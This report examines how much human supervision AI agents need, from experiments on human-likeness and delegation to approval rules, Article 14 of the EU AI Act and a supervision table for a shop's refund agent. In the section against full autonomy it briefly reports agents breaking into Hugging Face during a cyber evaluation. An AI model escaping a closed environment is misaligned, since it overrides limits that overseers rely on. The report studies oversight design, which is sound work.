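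The tester should record when the employee stops each refund and whether the payment would already have gone out. The tester should also count the correct refunds the employee blocks, because she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. It also helps to measure how well she does the same work alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) makes this comparison in an experiment on manipulative web pages, where each participant completes eight tasks alone and supervises an agent through another eight. If the employee decides more refunds correctly alone than with the agent's proposals, the proposals may be misleading her.

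Telling her the results may improve her supervision. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, although practice may explain part of the gain. The effect of meeting an error may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it is a reason to spread the planted errors over the year instead of testing her in a single week.

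## Testing whether human-likeness changes the autonomy people grant

The shop's employee can catch errors only in the refunds she reviews, and the owner decides which ones she reviews. He should base that decision on how often the refund agent is wrong and what its errors cost. Suppose the vendor releases an update that gives the agent a name, Robin, and a friendly portrait. The approval screen used to read "Refund recommended, 38 dollars" and now reads "I've looked at the photos and I think we owe her this one." The model, the tools and the error rate stay the same. If the owner then raises the approval limit from 100 to 500 dollars because Robin seems sensible, he has granted the agent more autonomy in response to a change of style.

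It is still unknown whether human-likeness changes how much autonomy people grant an AI system. Researchers have run many experiments on human-likeness and trust, but trusting a system is different from letting it act without approval. The experiments that come closest to measuring such permission have produced conflicting results.

### Design and impression

Human-likeness consists of features of the system, such as Robin's name, portrait and conversational style. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as a mind or feelings, to the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and calls the deliberate use of humanlike cues "anthropomimesis". Either can occur without the other. An employee may see Robin's portrait as a gimmick, while a programmer may talk about a plain command-line tool as if it had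 moods.

Experimenters can randomly assign a chatbot's design but not the impression it makes, so evidence about impressions is weaker. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that people who saw a chatbot as more humanlike also tended to trust it more. Yet when the researchers randomly assigned some people a more humanlike chatbot, average trust did not rise. The correlation may simply reflect differences between people, since trusting people may also be quicker to see a chatbot as humanlike.

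Impressions are also hard to measure. In the first of two studies, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 75 per cent described the chatbot as conscious on a rating scale. But when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, while about 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5 per cent the speed of the replies. Evidently, people may attribute qualities to a chatbot on a rating scale that few would mention unprompted. Experimenters should therefore ask such questions only after recording what people do.

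### From liking to permission

Studies of human-likeness measure at least five outcomes. The table puts them in order, with the one closest to autonomy granted at the bottom.

| Outcome | Typical measure | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | A rating | The employee enjoys working with Robin |
| Stated trust | A questionnaire | She says that Robin is reliable |
| Following advice | Whether people change an answer to match the system's | She accepts Robin's view that the customer did not drop the kettle |
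| Handing over a task | Whether people use the system or do the work themselves | She lets Robin write the replies |
| Permission to act without approval | A setting, or a decision to stop approving | The owner raises the limit to 500 dollars |

A change in one outcome doesn't necessarily change the next. The employee may like Robin and still check every refund. The owner may raise the limit because approvals are tedious, without trusting Robin more.

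In *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), 72 people used an online shopping assistant that sometimes only recommended products and sometimes acted for them. For some participants, the assistant also previewed its actions and gave reasons. These participants reported trusting it more, but they weren't reliably less likely to override it. Measuring only trust might therefore have led researchers to conclude that the previews reduced intervention.

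### The car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley make the best-known argument that human-likeness should increase reliance. They reason that a name and a voice lead people to attribute a mind to a machine. People expect something with a mind to sense its surroundings, plan, and control its own actions, so the machine seems more competent and they trust it to do its job. The argument extends to the autonomy people grant only if those who trust the machine more also check it less.

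Waytz and colleagues tested the argument on 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female, and had a recorded human voice give the explanations. On the second of two courses, another vehicle pulled out and struck the car of every participant but one, who was driving the ordinary car. The researchers had designed this accident to be unavoidable.

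The table compares Iris with the unnamed self-driving car. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

| Measure | Result for Iris |
|---|---|
| Attribution of a mind | Higher, d = 0.65 |
| Liking | No significant difference |
| Self-reported trust | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
| Behavioural trust | Higher, d = 0.68 |
| Overall trust, combining the self-reported and behavioural measures | Higher, d = 0.48 |
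| Blame for the accident | Lower, d = 0.44 |

Waytz and colleagues measured "behavioural trust" as calmness during the crash, using the rise in each person's heart rate and students' ratings, from video, of how startled the person looked. The two measures were only weakly correlated (r = 0.28). Someone who trusts a car may well stay calmer when another vehicle hits it, but a pleasant voice could also relax people without changing their opinion of the car's driving.

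Participants could switch on the self-driving features with buttons on the steering wheel, so the time they left those features on would have directly measured the autonomy they granted. The analysis instead uses heart rate and startle, neither of which is a decision about control. One of the eight trust questions was about people's willingness to give up control to the car, but the combined score for those questions did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars.

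Waytz and colleagues also report that attributing a mind to the car statistically accounts for the effect on trust. In this analysis, they treat the three cars as steps on a single scale, from ordinary to self-driving to Iris, so part of the result comes from the difference between driving a car and being driven by one, not from names or voices.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that a grant from General Motors supported the research, and that car makers wanted to know whether people were willing to hand over control. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it helps explain why the paper treats more trust as an improvement. For an assessor, more trust is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it.

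### Trust in chatbots and shopping agents

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second study was much larger, with 2,400 people in six countries. They varied the chatbot's design and its sociability. The humanlike design had a name such as Alex, an informal tone, emojis and varying response speeds. In the humanlike sociability condition, the chatbot was warm, empathetic and inclined to ask follow-up questions. It never claimed to be human. People rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale when both its design and sociability were humanlike, and about 0.2 points more when only one was.

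The researchers then measured trust with a trust game, in which a player decides how much to entrust to a partner who may or may not return a share. People entrusted almost the same amount to the most and the least humanlike chatbots (p = 0.97). About 600 people played with each chatbot, so a true difference of more than about 0.12 standard deviations is unlikely. The study could therefore have detected an effect far smaller than the one Waytz and colleagues reported.

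The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot and were more inclined to use it again. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but little sociability had the opposite effects. These analyses were exploratory. Six countries and three humanlike versions give 18 comparisons for each outcome, and about one would be significant by chance. The country differences justify running the next experiment in several countries, but they are too uncertain to guide product design.

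Human-likeness may also interact with other features of an agent. *Trust Formation in AI Delegation* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act for users and can explain themselves. In an online experiment with 900 people, humanlike features reduced trust in an agent that gave explanations. In a laboratory experiment with 57 people, the agent that was humanlike and gave explanations was the most trusted. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to engagement, since people in the laboratory may have paid more attention to both the explanations and the social cues. They may be right, but the experiments also differed in setting and participants, and 57 people are too few to confirm it.

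Deng, Li and Zhang (2024) registered a trial, *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, apparently for the same project, in which they planned to measure trust with a trust game against the agent. They submitted the registration in July 2024, more than six weeks after the stated start of the intervention, so it protects less than usual against choosing the analysis to suit the data.

### Following advice

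Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni which suggest that people may like a humanlike agent more but follow it less. In one, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In another, a voice agent gave its opinion on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged you. People again preferred the humanlike agent but listened more to the robotic one.

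Her explanation is automation bias, here meaning a tendency to see machines as more objective than people. If she is right, Robin's chatty style might lead the employee to treat a recommendation as one more opinion and check it. Checking would help if the recommendation was wrong but would otherwise waste time.

Her other two experiments fit this explanation less well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, people became less cooperative towards the humanlike agent over time. They may have expected more loyalty from it, which isn't the same as doubting its objectivity. In a self-driving simulation, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent. Georgia Tech gives no sample sizes. The trivia result also relates people's behaviour to their impression of the agent, so it has the same weakness as the correlation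 between anthropomorphism and trust.

### Handing over work

Two experiments measured whether people let a more humanlike system do more of their work, with opposite results. In *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements*, 397 people completed personal and professional writing tasks with AI systems that varied in human-likeness. They used more of the text from the more humanlike systems, especially in professional tasks, and rated those systems as more trustworthy and intelligent.

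Using the AI's text grants it less autonomy than letting it act alone, because the writer can read the text before using it. Participants also sent more prompts to the humanlike systems, so they may have directed the work more while writing less of it. They tended to underestimate how much the AI had contributed, particularly when it was humanlike, so a survey of how much users delegate could miss part of the effect.

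Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, came closer to measuring permission. In their online game, 660 people looked for the most valuable of 35 cards. A green card, worth 10 tokens, was always visible. A player who searched in person chose a probability of success, E, and paid 25E² tokens for it. Success revealed a red card worth 40 tokens, so the expected payoff was

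10 + 30E − 25E²

which is highest at E = 0.6 and gives 19 tokens. The alternative was to delegate the search to an assistant. This was free, but a successful assistant always picked a blue card worth 24 tokens, so with a success rate of e the expected payoff was 10 + 14e. An assistant that succeeded 80 per cent of the time was worth 21.2 tokens, and one that succeeded 60 per cent of the time was worth 18.4. Players did best to delegate every time to the better assistant and never to the worse one.

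Some players had a human assistant, whose choices the researchers had recorded earlier. Another 365 players had a virtual assistant whose only humanlike feature was a name. The table shows how often players delegated.

| Virtual assistant | 60 per cent success rate | 80 per cent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 62.5 per cent | 74.1 per cent |
| "Jennifer" | 62.4 per cent | 69.6 per cent |
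| "Charles" | 57.7 per cent | 67.7 per cent |
| Best policy | 0 per cent | 100 per cent |

Giving the assistant a name made it seem more human, but people did not delegate more to it. They delegated less to the better assistant when it had a name, and this difference is significant in simple comparisons. It is no longer significant in regressions that account for each person making ten decisions with each assistant. In those regressions, the estimated effect of a name is a decrease of 5 or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The data therefore don't show that a name reduces delegation, but they make an increase of more than about 3 points unlikely.

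Delegating in this game gave the assistant permission to act, because it chose the card without asking. But players decided again each round whether to delegate, and they could not watch the assistant or stop it. The owner's 500-dollar limit, by contrast, stays in force until he changes it.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Liking an agent is separate from following it, so Scott-Sharoni's participants could like the humanlike agent more and still follow it less. The trust game and the driving simulator also measure different kinds of trust. A player who entrusts money to a chatbot has to judge whether it will share the proceeds, while a passenger has to judge whether the car can drive. Waytz and colleagues' argument concerns only competence, so the null result in the trust game is weaker evidence against it than it first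 appears.

Perceived competence may explain reliance on AI better than human-likeness does. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, humanlike features did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent, and average trust did not rise. In the writing experiment, humanlike features made the AI seem more intelligent, and people used more of its text. Human-likeness may therefore increase reliance only when it also makes a system seem better at the job. However, in a survey of 1,007 people by the team that ran the writing experiment, perceived anthropomorphism and trustworthiness predicted willingness to delegate writing, but perceived intelligence did not.

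The task also affects how people respond to a chatbot. In three experiments with 624 people, Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, found that users want more warmth and empathy from a chatbot for human-like tasks and less for computer-like ones. Human-like tasks also led people to attribute more of a mind to the chatbot but trust it less, the reverse of what the argument about Iris predicts. The refund agent does both kinds of work, so its friendly style might suit a reply to an upset customer but make the employee doubt that it has matched the order number correctly.

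### Whether autonomy makes a system seem human

Conversely, autonomy may make an AI seem more human-like. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. People who read that the AI was autonomous attributed more of a mind to it, including more sentience. But describing the AI as sentient increased perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous increased perceived sentience.

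Perceived autonomy seems to make a system appear more human, though human-likeness has a stronger effect on perceived autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues define autonomy as a capacity for self-government, which suggests a being with aims of its own. A higher refund limit doesn't suggest this, so changing a permission setting would probably have a smaller effect on how human a system appears than these descriptions of autonomy did.

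In the driving simulator, participants experienced the cars instead of reading a description. They attributed far more of a mind to the unnamed self-driving car than to the ordinary one (d = 1.44), a difference more than twice as large as the one that Iris's name and voice added. However, to measure this, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. A self-driving car literally does some of these things, so high ratings may partly reflect the car's functions rather than a belief that it has a mind.

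Usage records can't show whether human-likeness changes how much autonomy people grant, because the influence can run both ways. If users who turn on auto-approve also describe their agent as a colleague, they may have trusted it because it seemed human, or it may have come to seem human because they let it work alone. Perceived autonomy could also make people more cautious. In Pauketat and colleagues' experiments, describing an AI as autonomous increased the perceived threat from AI in general more than describing one as sentient did.

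### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to have varied an agent's human-likeness and recorded either permission settings or interruptions. Several studies have measured how much autonomy people grant an assistant, but did not vary how humanlike it seemed. Yan recorded every approval and denial. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* recorded overrides, but varied only the assistant's freedom to act and the information it gave. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) logged when 73 people did tasks themselves and when they delegated them to an assistant.

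There is also little direct evidence about supervisors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, suggests that a humanlike AI may be easier for its supervisor to relate to but may also increase bias. This is a reasonable concern about the shop's employee, but the workshops didn't measure this effect. When Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they decide on permissions, they mainly cited the scope and risk of the action, the task and the environment. Human-likeness may matter little compared with these, although people swayed by a name might not notice or admit it.

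### An experiment on permission

In a direct test, all participants would use the same agent but be randomly assigned a humanlike or a plain interface. They could supervise a simulated shop's refunds for an hour, approving each one themselves unless they turned on auto-approve. They should lose some pay for every wrong refund, because otherwise they could turn on auto-approve to save effort without risking any money. The main outcome would be the share of each group that turns it on.

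The required number of participants depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that turn on auto-approve in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 is for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent therefore requires about 1,090 people per group. A baseline of 20 per cent is plausible because new users of Claude Code fully auto-approve about 20 per cent of their sessions, although the experiment would count people, not sessions.

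| Share with the plain interface | Share with the humanlike interface | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 22 per cent | 6,500 |
| 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 1,090 |
| 20 per cent | 30 per cent | 290 |
| 20 per cent | 36 per cent | 120 |

Earlier results suggest roughly what to expect. Suppose that trust follows a bell curve, that people turn on auto-approve when their trust passes a threshold, and that 20 per cent do so with the plain interface. An increase in trust of 0.48 standard deviations, as with Iris, would raise the share to about 36 per cent. An increase of 0.12, about the largest compatible with the trust game's results, would raise it to about 24 per cent. An experiment with 1,090 people per group would almost certainly detect the larger effect but would detect the smaller one only about half the time. The test should be two-sided because Scott-Sharoni's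 results suggest that the share could also fall.

Recruiting fewer people and counting more decisions from each would be a poor way to save money. In *Delegating or Doing?*, differences between people accounted for about half the variance in how much they used the assistant. If the same is true of permissions, sixteen decisions by one person provide about as much information as two decisions by different people.

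The two interfaces must differ only in style. The humanlike agent should make the same tool calls and give the same facts. It should also use about the same number of words, because the more humanlike chatbot in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study wrote more, and people wrote more in response. Participants should answer questions about the agent's competence and human-likeness at the end. Their answers would help show whether any effect depends on perceived competence, but the main analysis should compare the groups as assigned, not people who did and didn't find the agent humanlike.

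Interruptions are harder to interpret because the humanlike interface may persuade hesitant people to turn on auto-approve. The people using that setting would then differ between the two groups, and so might their interruption rates. A safer test would be to plant the same wrong refunds in both groups and count how many each group stops by any means, whether or not people are using auto-approve. That would show whether supervisors let through more errors when the agent is humanlike.

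The refund agent's vendor could run this test, though a single shop could not. The vendor could randomly assign new shops that agree to take part in a product test to either Robin or the plain interface, and record each shop's approval limit after a month. Each shop would count as one participant, however many refunds it handled. The test would measure the standing permission a shop gives an agent to spend the shop's own money, which no experiment on human-likeness described here has measured.

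## Deciding how much supervision a task needs

The supervision a task needs depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it, regardless of the agent's style. Some researchers also argue that people should keep some minimum level of control over every task.

### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as people give an agent more control. They conclude that people must always keep some control.

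The premise is plausible if everything else stays the same, since the refund agent can do more damage with a $5,000 limit than with a $100 one. But Feng and colleagues make exceptions for closed environments, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that intervening may make the result worse.

A competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, came close to a closed environment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the 2025 final, in which AI systems searched software for security flaws and the rules prohibited human involvement. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. A bad repair presumably lost a team points and broke nothing outside the competition.

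But an agent may get out of an environment that was meant to be closed. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Reed and colleagues cite press coverage of the incident when they warn that an agent might break free of constraints that keep it from its goal. Somebody therefore has to test whether the environment is closed, and it helps if a person can shut the agent down if the test turns out to be wrong.

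Whether intervention makes results worse is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an agent gets a share e of its cases wrong, and that a reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but also overturns a share f of the correct decisions. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

At an error rate of 5 per cent, the refund agent gets 50 of 1,000 refunds wrong. The shop's employee stops 54 per cent of the errors she sees, or 27 if she sees all 50. If she also blocks more than 27 of the 950 correct refunds, or about 2.8 per cent, she causes more errors than she prevents. If the agent were wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, blocking three correct refunds in a thousand would be enough to do that. The two kinds of error aren't equally bad, though, because a customer whose refund she blocks can complain, while a stranger who receives one by mistake may keep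 quiet.

Neither exception justifies an agent that nobody can stop. Even Feng and colleagues' L5 agent has an emergency off-switch. If an off-switch counts as "some human control", Feng and colleagues disagree with Mitchell and colleagues less than they seem to.

Mitchell and colleagues' premise also doesn't establish which step to rule out. If rising risk were enough to rule out a step, it would rule out letting the refund agent issue even small refunds alone. The best reason for treating the last step differently is that a mistake nobody can stop or undo may keep doing damage. Ghanem reaches a similar conclusion after considering how much checking could be handed to other models and conventional software. He leaves people three jobs, none of which requires approving individual actions: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for what it does, and halting it as a last resort.

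### Requiring approval of every action

A law could nevertheless require such approvals. Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular patterns of interaction, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks policymakers should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. It concludes from its study that this will require new infrastructure for monitoring agents after deployment and new ways for people and AI to manage risk together.

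Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that agents have made the company's customers more productive, but acknowledges that less oversight leaves more room for agents to misread what users want. Anthropic sells these agents, and they would be less convenient if users had to constantly approve their actions. This commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but not to dismiss the argument.

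That evidence is mixed. In Yan's short experiment, people who approved every action blocked more actions they hadn't requested than people who set standing rules did. But Ghanem hypothesizes that, at high volume, people would catch more errors by checking a sample of what a tightly limited agent had done than by approving each action. He reports no experiment testing this. Even if he is right, catching an error afterwards is useful only if someone can still correct it.

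Anthropic's alternative is also harder to enforce, because an inspector can easily see whether an approval button exists but can't easily see whether the person pressing it could recognise a problem. Ghanem suggests indicators such as how long reviews take compared with the time available and how quickly people can halt the system in a drill. He also suggests tracking how often a reviewer overrules the system, since in his view somebody who never overrules a system with a known error rate is not reviewing it.

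The last indicator is reliable only with enough cases. If 5 per cent of the refunds the employee sees are wrong and she recognises 60 per cent of those, she should overrule about 3 per cent of the total. If she reviews 60 refunds in a month, there is a 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16 per cent, chance that she overrules none, even if she is checking as well as usual. Over three months that chance falls to about 0.4 per cent, so a quarter without an objection would be good reason to suspect that she has stopped reading.

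Anthropic's objection is convincing against a rule that covers every action, but much weaker against one that covers only large payments or other actions that are hard to undo, because these may be rare enough for people to read each request properly.

### What Article 14 requires

European law is closer to Anthropic's position than to universal approval. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

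- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

A provider could meet all of this without asking anyone to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

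Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. Refunds are not on the list, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover the shop's agent. If the shop also used the agent to evaluate employees' performance, that use would probably be covered.

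According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the first ability on the list may be hard to provide. Reed and colleagues point out that knowledge about an AI system is spread across its supply chain. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not how a particular firm will use it, and the firm may never hear about those failures. A conscientious supervisor could therefore lack the information she needs to recognise a problem.

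### Certificates of maximum autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates of maximum autonomy. Each certificate would cover an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools, in a particular environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a private company.

The developer would give the issuer a working agent to test privately, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuer would run its own tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or better evidence. Other developers and agents could then look up the certificate before working with the agent.

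A certificate would lapse when the agent's specifications or environment changed. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. The developer would have to apply again, although the issuer could process minor updates faster. This is sensible, but developers who often change their product's model could have to recertify it almost continuously. A private issuer that depended on developers' fees would also have a reason to be lenient.

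Even with a reliable certificate, the shop would still have much to decide. An L4 certificate would not limit the size of refunds, and it is unclear whether the certificate would remain valid if a customer changed the settings. A lower level also doesn't guarantee a lower risk. Feng and colleagues judge that an L5 agent that can earn money alone and an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval pose similar risks.

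### What users want

Research suggests that users want different levels of supervision for different tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They answered "the entire amount" 15 per cent of the time and "none" 16 per cent of the time. People wanted the most automation for travel and communication, and the least for mental health and emotional support, where 32 per cent of the answers were "none".

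Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while a human keeps oversight or the final say. Some written answers clearly support this, such as one from a person who wanted to approve appointments before the agent confirmed them. But only 8.8 per cent of the usable written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or final authority, while 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Some people may have taken approval for granted because the question was about how the AI should perform the task, but the answers don't show that most people want to approve what an agent does.

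Trying an agent may strengthen people's wish to approve its actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor but 2.40 for choosing which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers had classed the assignment task as higher-stakes. The agent only recommended a file, which the student could check, whereas nobody could unsend the email.

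All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that users regret that the agent acted without authorisation, rather than the quality of its work. The two kinds of regret are hard to separate here because the students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks (3.70 out of 5). As Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge, the email also differed from the assignment in several ways, so the study can't show whether irreversibility or having an outside recipient mattered more.

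These results may still be consistent with the survey, in which communication had the largest share of people who wanted the AI to do everything. Someone may want an agent to write a whole email and still want to press "send" themselves.

One compromise is for the agent to ask for approval only when something looks risky. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, had 450 people use an agent that spoke for them in a simulated online chat with colleagues or relatives. Some approved every message, some approved only messages that a detector flagged as sensitive, and some could only watch. When the agent had full access to people's private information, those who approved only flagged messages were 0.8 points less concerned about privacy on a seven-point scale than those who approved everything, and trusted the agent 0.5 points more. They were not significantly more willing to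 use it.

The benefit depended on whether the agent had personal information. When it had none, the estimates imply that privacy concern was about one point higher with selective approval than with full approval, perhaps because a warning makes people suspect danger even when there is little. The researchers also replaced 14 participants whose detector had given only false warnings or had missed sensitive messages without ever giving a correct warning, so the results provide little evidence about how people would react to a detector that fails.

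People also overlooked disclosures they would have wanted to stop. Of the 150 people whose agent used their private information freely, 37 per cent did not notice that its messages revealed something they had asked to keep from the others in the chat.

In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) compared automatic and confirmed actions more directly. They had 451 employed adults complete a business-travel request with a German-language chatbot that either used its tools automatically or asked for confirmation first. Whether the chatbot asked first affected people's combined ratings of trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness, and age played an important part in the responses. The difference in ratings doesn't show which version people preferred, but the effect of age suggests that one default may not suit everyone.

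All four studies covered only the preferences of an agent's users. They left out other people the agent affects, such as the shop's customers, who can't change the agent's settings and may not know that it is handling their complaint. Users' preferences are useful for deciding which approval requests they will tolerate, but the shop also has to consider harm to people who have no say.

### Five criteria for the refund agent

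Ghanem offers a way to decide action by action. He developed it for software security, but its five criteria apply to other work too:

- **Consequence** is how much harm a wrong action would do.
- **Reversibility** is whether, and how fast, someone could undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- **Time pressure** compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
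- **Ease of verification** depends on whether there is a check that doesn't share the agent's weaknesses.
- **Exposure to attack** is whether an adversary can influence what the agent sees.

An action can run with only later review, or none, if it is reversible, has minor consequences, is easy to verify and is not exposed to attack. If it fails one of these conditions, a person should monitor it and be able to stop it. Actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences need approval if there is time for it. If there isn't, monitoring is acceptable as long as the action is reversible or easy to verify. The agent should only advise if the action is hard to verify and is either exposed to attack or has serious consequences.

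These rules are too strict for the shop if applied literally. A 38-dollar refund for a cracked kettle is hard to verify, because the customer may have dropped it. It is also exposed to attack, because the customer writes the email and gains from lying. Under the rules, the agent could only advise on this refund, as with the 240-dollar coffee machine.

The shop can change the task so that it needs less supervision. Software can do the routine checks on the amount, the account and repeated refunds. The owner can decide to believe customers about damage below 100 dollars and accept the loss from some dishonest claims. The software then verifies everything the shop's policy requires. The shop can also hold each payment for a working day so that the employee can cancel it. With these changes, exposure to attack is the only remaining problem, and monitoring is enough supervision.

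A second AI model could do some of the checking, but only if it makes different mistakes. Ghanem measures the overlap by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If the second model misses 60 per cent of the refund agent's errors but only 30 per cent of errors that a tester planted, the ratio is 2. The two models share blind spots, so the checker catches fewer of the agent's errors than its results on the planted errors suggest.

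With these changes, the shop could supervise its agent as follows. Time pressure is low throughout, since a customer can wait until morning.

| Action | Consequence | Reversible | Easy to verify | Exposed to attack | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Low | Nothing to undo | Yes, the order must match the sender | Slightly | Later review |
| Refund up to 100 dollars | Low | Yes, during the hold | Yes, under the shop's policy | Yes | Monitoring |
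| Refund above 100 dollars | High | Yes, during the hold | Partly | Yes | Approval |
| Settle a warranty dispute | Often high | Partly | No | Yes | The employee decides and the agent advises |
| Confirm a refund in fixed wording | Low | No | Yes | Slightly | Later review |
| Send any other reply | Possibly high | No | No | Yes | Approval |

Ghanem's rules are ambiguous about the fixed confirmation. Because it is irreversible but otherwise safe, one rule allows monitoring and another requires approval. Reviewing it after it is sent is less strict than either, but reasonable here because software supplies the wording and the agent can't add a promise.

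Other replies, including refusals, need closer supervision than the shop gives them now. The system holds only large refunds for approval, so refusals never reach the employee. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that her guarantee has expired, no money moves, so the mistake doesn't trigger the approval limit or show up on the bank statement. A supervisor who sees only payments may notice overly generous refunds but will miss wrongful refusals like this one.

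The extra work is modest. If 50 of the month's 200 replies don't use the fixed wording, the employee would have 110 decisions a month, including the 60 refunds she already approves. That is about five per working day, and at two minutes each they would take under four hours a month. Ghanem also advises reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

Monitoring small refunds works only if the hold lasts until the employee has had a chance to review them. A refund that the agent issues at nine in the evening should therefore wait until she is back. The shop could also set a daily cap, because a limit of 100 dollars per refund doesn't limit the total when many dishonest customers each claim one. Small refunds came to about 2,000 dollars in the month, or less than 70 dollars a day, so a daily cap of 300 dollars would rarely interfere. Software can pause payments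 at the cap without asking anyone, since the employee can easily restart them.

The agent should never be able to change the limit, the cap or the refund policy. Ghanem reserves such changes for a person who answers for the results, in this case the shop's owner. The owner should review the table again whenever the vendor changes the model or adds a tool, for the same reason that Feng and colleagues' certificates would lapse. If the vendor connected the agent to the warehouse system, for example, the owner would need to add a row to the table before the agent changed any stock records.
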